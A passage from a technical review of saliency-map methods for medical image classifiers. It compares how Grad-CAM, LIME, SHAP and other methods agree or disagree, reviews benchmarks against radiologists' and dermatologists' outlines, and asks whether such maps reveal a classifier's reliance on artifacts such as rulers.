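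The rank correlation of −0.50 comes from ranking the regions by absolute value. Ranking them by signed value gives +0.50 for the same two maps, so a published correlation means little unless the researchers report how they treated the signs.

LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of only 0.001 on the photographs. These results aren't comparable. LIME and Kernel SHAP both work by hiding regions of the image, and here they used the same regions, taken from existing outlines of the objects. The gradient methods were compared by their rankings of individual pixels.

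Pixel-level disagreement between saliency maps can be mostly noise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared maps of malaria-infected blood cells, and the differences between integrated gradients and SHAP looked like salt-and-pepper speckle. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, a variant that weights feature maps without using gradients, differed across large connected areas. Two speckled maps could assign the same total relevance to a ruler and still have a pixel correlation near zero, so for artifacts it would be better to compare the total relevance inside the mask.

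### Which disagreements show that a map is wrong

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many disagreements to five choices that are built into the methods:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- which reference image to compare with
- which path to follow from the reference to the photograph
- which altered images to try
- which quantity to pass back through the network

Methods that differ in these choices answer different questions, and the survey calls it "usually ill-posed" to ask which one is correct.

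That is reasonable for the maps as mathematics, but someone checking whether a classifier relies on a ruler wants to know how much the score changes without the ruler. In the invented case, only the occlusion map shows this. The gradient map contains no error, but it would mislead anyone who took it as evidence that the classifier ignores the ruler.

Several disagreements on skin images should be of this harmless kind. Integrated gradients should give different results for black ink with a black baseline than with a white one. Occlusion and Shapley values should disagree about ten ruler ticks when any one tick is enough to produce the full response. Disagreements with known causes like these don't indicate a bug, though some of the maps may still be more useful than others for detecting reliance.

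Other disagreements do reveal an error, most clearly when a map's values don't add up to the total its method requires. *AtomEx* (2026), which compares explanations of a vision transformer on chest X-rays, has two examples. The integrated gradients, computed in 32 steps from a black image, fell far from their required total. AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation for transformers, passed only 48% of the score for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and 17% of the score for edema (fluid in the lung) back to the pixels. Both methods overlapped less with radiologists' outlines of effusions than Grad-CAM did, but *AtomEx* rightly treats their low scores as weak evidence about the methods themselves. Computing the integrated gradients in more steps might correct their total.

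A map is also misleading if it contradicts an intervention test, however many other maps agree with it.

Practitioners seldom settle disagreements between methods this way. Krishna's team showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations of predictions from a model that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. In 86% of the responses, people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know what to do. Disagreements are easier to settle for image classifiers, because researchers can erase a ruler from a photograph, and reoffending models have no easy equivalent.

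### How much the methods disagree on medical images

The available numbers from 2026 come from chest X-rays. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet and a vision transformer on these images. For each saliency map, they calculated the lift of the chest region, which they call enrichment, and correlated these values between methods.

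| Methods compared | DenseNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and SHAP | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| LIME and SHAP | 0.06 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Grad-CAM and LIME | 0.06 to 0.45 | 0.08 to 0.22 |

(Where the study gives one range for two pairs of methods, the table repeats it.)

LIME agreed least with the other methods on the DenseNet, and Grad-CAM agreed least on the transformer, so two methods that agree on one network may disagree on another. But these correlations compare one number per map, so two maps that marked opposite lungs could still count as agreeing.

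The choice of method can also change the conclusion of a before-and-after comparison. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, fine-tuned three networks on chest X-rays and measured the overlap between each network's saliency maps before and after fine-tuning. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. LayerCAM weights every position by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map a single weight.

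| Network | IoU with LayerCAM | IoU with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The most stable maps come from InceptionV3 under LayerCAM and from DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, which is too strong because ResNet50V2 ranks last with both methods. Some of the difference may also come from how much of the image each method highlights, since broad maps overlap more easily. Still, someone who retrains a skin classifier to ignore rulers could be misled by checking only one kind of map, because whether the highlighting appears to move off the ruler may depend on the method.

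### Is agreement among several methods evidence?

Agreement is good evidence only if the methods would make different mistakes. Suppose that 20% of classifiers rely on rulers. Suppose also that each method marks the ruler in 80% of the classifiers that rely on it and in 30% of those that don't. If $n$ methods all mark the ruler and their errors are independent, the odds that the classifier relies on it are

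$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^n$$

One bright map raises the probability from 20% to 40%, and three independent ones raise it to 83%. If the three methods always mark the ruler in the same classifiers, the second and third maps add no information and the probability stays at 40%.

Saliency methods can have much in common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states that relevance propagation with the epsilon rule reduces to gradient-times-input on a network of ReLU units without bias terms, so the two methods must agree on such a network. Filling masked regions with gray can mislead both LIME and Kernel SHAP if the classifier treats gray regions as colored patches.

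*Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis* found that guided backpropagation, gradient SHAP, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients marked similar areas on brain scans. The study plausibly attributes this to the methods' common use of the learned weights, but it also says that the convergence "adds validity" to the marked areas. That reads too much into the agreement, because all four methods depend on gradients or a modified version of them, which makes their results closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Guided backpropagation's maps are also doubtful evidence because they changed little in several of the randomization tests.

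In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, all five methods highlighted the watermark even in networks that did not use it. This is direct evidence that the methods share a flaw, and a majority vote among them would have wrongly indicated that those networks relied on the watermark.

Similar scores also don't show that two methods agree, because their maps can score the same while marking different places. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tested Grad-CAM and a variant called HiResCAM on 49 photographs of diseased retinas. The two methods' Dice scores against experts' outlines were almost identical, at 0.1261 and 0.1263, and both were low.

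Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, made Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP maps for a malaria classifier and kept the hottest quarter of each map. They counted a method as supporting a prediction if its map had an IoU of at least 0.50 with the parasite's annotated box, whether or not it agreed with the other methods. The classifier was right 73.8% of the time when none of the three methods supported its prediction and 89.5% of the time when all three did. A clinic would have no such box for a new patient, so it could not apply this test. The result also depends on the size of the box. A map that keeps a quarter of the image can reach an IoU of 0.50 only if the box covers between 12.5% and 50% of the image, so the higher accuracy may partly reflect parasites whose size made them easy to classify.

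### Seven methods against radiologists

The best comparison with human experts comes from radiology. Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, occlusion and relevance propagation, on ten findings in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (preprint 2021, published 2022). Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others independently outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark.

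Grad-CAM generally did best, but in the July 2022 version of the preprint its average IoU was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, which are often small, its IoU was 76.2% lower. Its IoU was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), so the human benchmark is not an upper limit.

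The result most relevant to artifacts is for support devices, such as tubes and wires. The network detected them with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time, and the IoU was 0.163. Like rulers, these devices are thin and sharply outlined. The network was trained to detect them, so it probably used the devices themselves, although it may also have used other signs that a patient was very ill. If Grad-CAM can fail to highlight a tube that the network was trained to find, a dark map over a ruler is poor evidence that a skin classifier ignores the ruler.

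### Grad-CAM against dermatologists' features

In *On the overlap between Grad-CAM saliency maps and explainable visual features* (2021), Nunnari, Kadir and Sonntag made a similar comparison on skin images. They trained a VGG16 and a ResNet50 on about 20,000 ISIC 2019 images and compared the Grad-CAM maps with expert masks of five dermoscopic features in 1,963 images. For each feature, they chose the threshold that gave the highest average IoU, which favors the maps.

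| Feature | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | 0.141 | 0.133 |
| Globules | 0.067 | 0.079 |
| Streaks | 0.062 | 0.041 |
| Negative network (light lines) | 0.044 | 0.100 |
| Milia-like cysts (small bright dots) | 0.019 | 0.032 |
| All five combined | 0.132 | 0.136 |

These values are low, but even the best networks trained to outline the features reached only 0.307. VGG16's finer grid (24 by 24 cells against 8 by 8) gave no general advantage. Some of the differences in values between features must come from how much area each feature covers.

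Nunnari's team also asked whether doctors could use a poor match as a sign that the classifier was wrong. For VGG16, the average IoU was 0.135 on correctly classified melanomas and 0.086 on misclassified ones. But for nevi it was slightly higher when the network was wrong, and ResNet50 showed no significant difference for either diagnosis. The drop for melanomas could also arise simply because each map explained the predicted class. The map of a missed melanoma showed the evidence for some other diagnosis, and there is little reason for that evidence to coincide with the features experts had outlined. Doctors also couldn't use this warning as it stands, because someone would have to outline the features first.

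Jalaboi, Winther and Galimzianova (2023), in *Dermatological Diagnosis Explainability Benchmark for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested 11 network designs on ordinary photographs of six skin conditions, including acne, psoriasis and actinic keratosis. Eight dermatologists had outlined the areas that supported each diagnosis. The benchmark's main score compares a Grad-CAM map $G$ with the combined outlines $E$ without a threshold:

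$$F_1 = \frac{2\sum_p \min(G_p, E_p)}{\sum_p G_p + \sum_p E_p}$$

The networks scored between 0.35 and 0.46. Individual dermatologists averaged 0.66 when compared with the combined outlines of the other seven, so even a network that perfectly imitated one dermatologist would score well below 1.

Another experiment from 2023 gave a much more favorable result. Two dermatologists in São Paulo graded maps of 100 melanomas that a network had classified correctly. For Grad-CAM, 93.6% of the gradings showed full or partial agreement with the clinical picture, compared with 84.6% to 89.8% for the other four methods. Only 40.0% of the Grad-CAM gradings showed full agreement.

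The scoring made high agreement almost inevitable. For asymmetry and borders, the dermatologists graded both the lesion and the map from 0 to 2, and a one-point difference counted as partial agreement. An uninformative method whose maps always got a 1 would therefore have agreed at least partly every time. Two grades chosen at random, with 0, 1 and 2 equally likely, would agree at least partly 78% of the time. The two asymmetry grades also didn't have to refer to the same part of the lesion. LIME did best on asymmetry, probably because its patchwork maps are nearly always asymmetric, as melanomas usually are.

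The experiment was also unlikely to catch an artifact. Another network had first isolated the lesion in each photograph, which removed most of the background and presumably most of the rulers and dark corners. The dermatologists saw only correctly classified melanomas, so they saw no cases in which an artifact had led the network to the wrong diagnosis.

### Why a faithful map can look wrong

These comparisons with experts all measure plausibility. Whether plausibility indicates faithfulness depends on what the classifier uses, which the map is supposed to show.

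| Classifier relies on | Map marks | Dermatologist's impression | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Lesion | Looks right | Yes |
| Lesion | Ink | Looks wrong | No, a false alarm |
| Ink | Ink | Looks wrong | Yes |
| Ink | Lesion | Looks right | No, a miss |

A dermatologist's impression of a saliency map is a good guide if the classifier relies on the lesion, but it misleads if the classifier relies on ink, because the most reassuring map is then the one that hides this reliance. Choosing a saliency method by how well its maps match experts' outlines, as a reader of Aksoy's ranking might, could therefore favor methods that miss artifacts.

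In a likely example from Jalaboi's benchmark, four of the networks correctly diagnosed a photograph of vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches, but their Grad-CAM maps marked a watermark. Jalaboi and colleagues suspect that these networks had overfitted to the training set. If the networks did rely on the watermark, the maps were faithful and revealed a serious fault, yet the benchmark would have given them a low score. If the networks ignored the watermark, the maps were wrong and the low score was correct. Erasing the watermark and running the networks again would have distinguished the two cases, but the benchmark didn't include such a test.

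Plausible maps don't reliably identify correct predictions either. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 decisions per network at the training hospital and at sites in California and Hanoi. They tried to separate the DenseNet's correct findings from its false ones by how concentrated the Grad-CAM heat was on the chest. At the training hospital, this gave an AUC of 0.484, slightly worse than guessing, while the network's confidence gave 0.646. In Hanoi, the concentration of heat was somewhat informative, with an AUC of 0.618, but confidence was still better, at 0.685.

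They then combined the two signals in a formula fitted at the training hospital. There, at a given level of confidence, predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong. In Hanoi the relationship was reversed, so adding the maps made error detection worse for the DenseNet.
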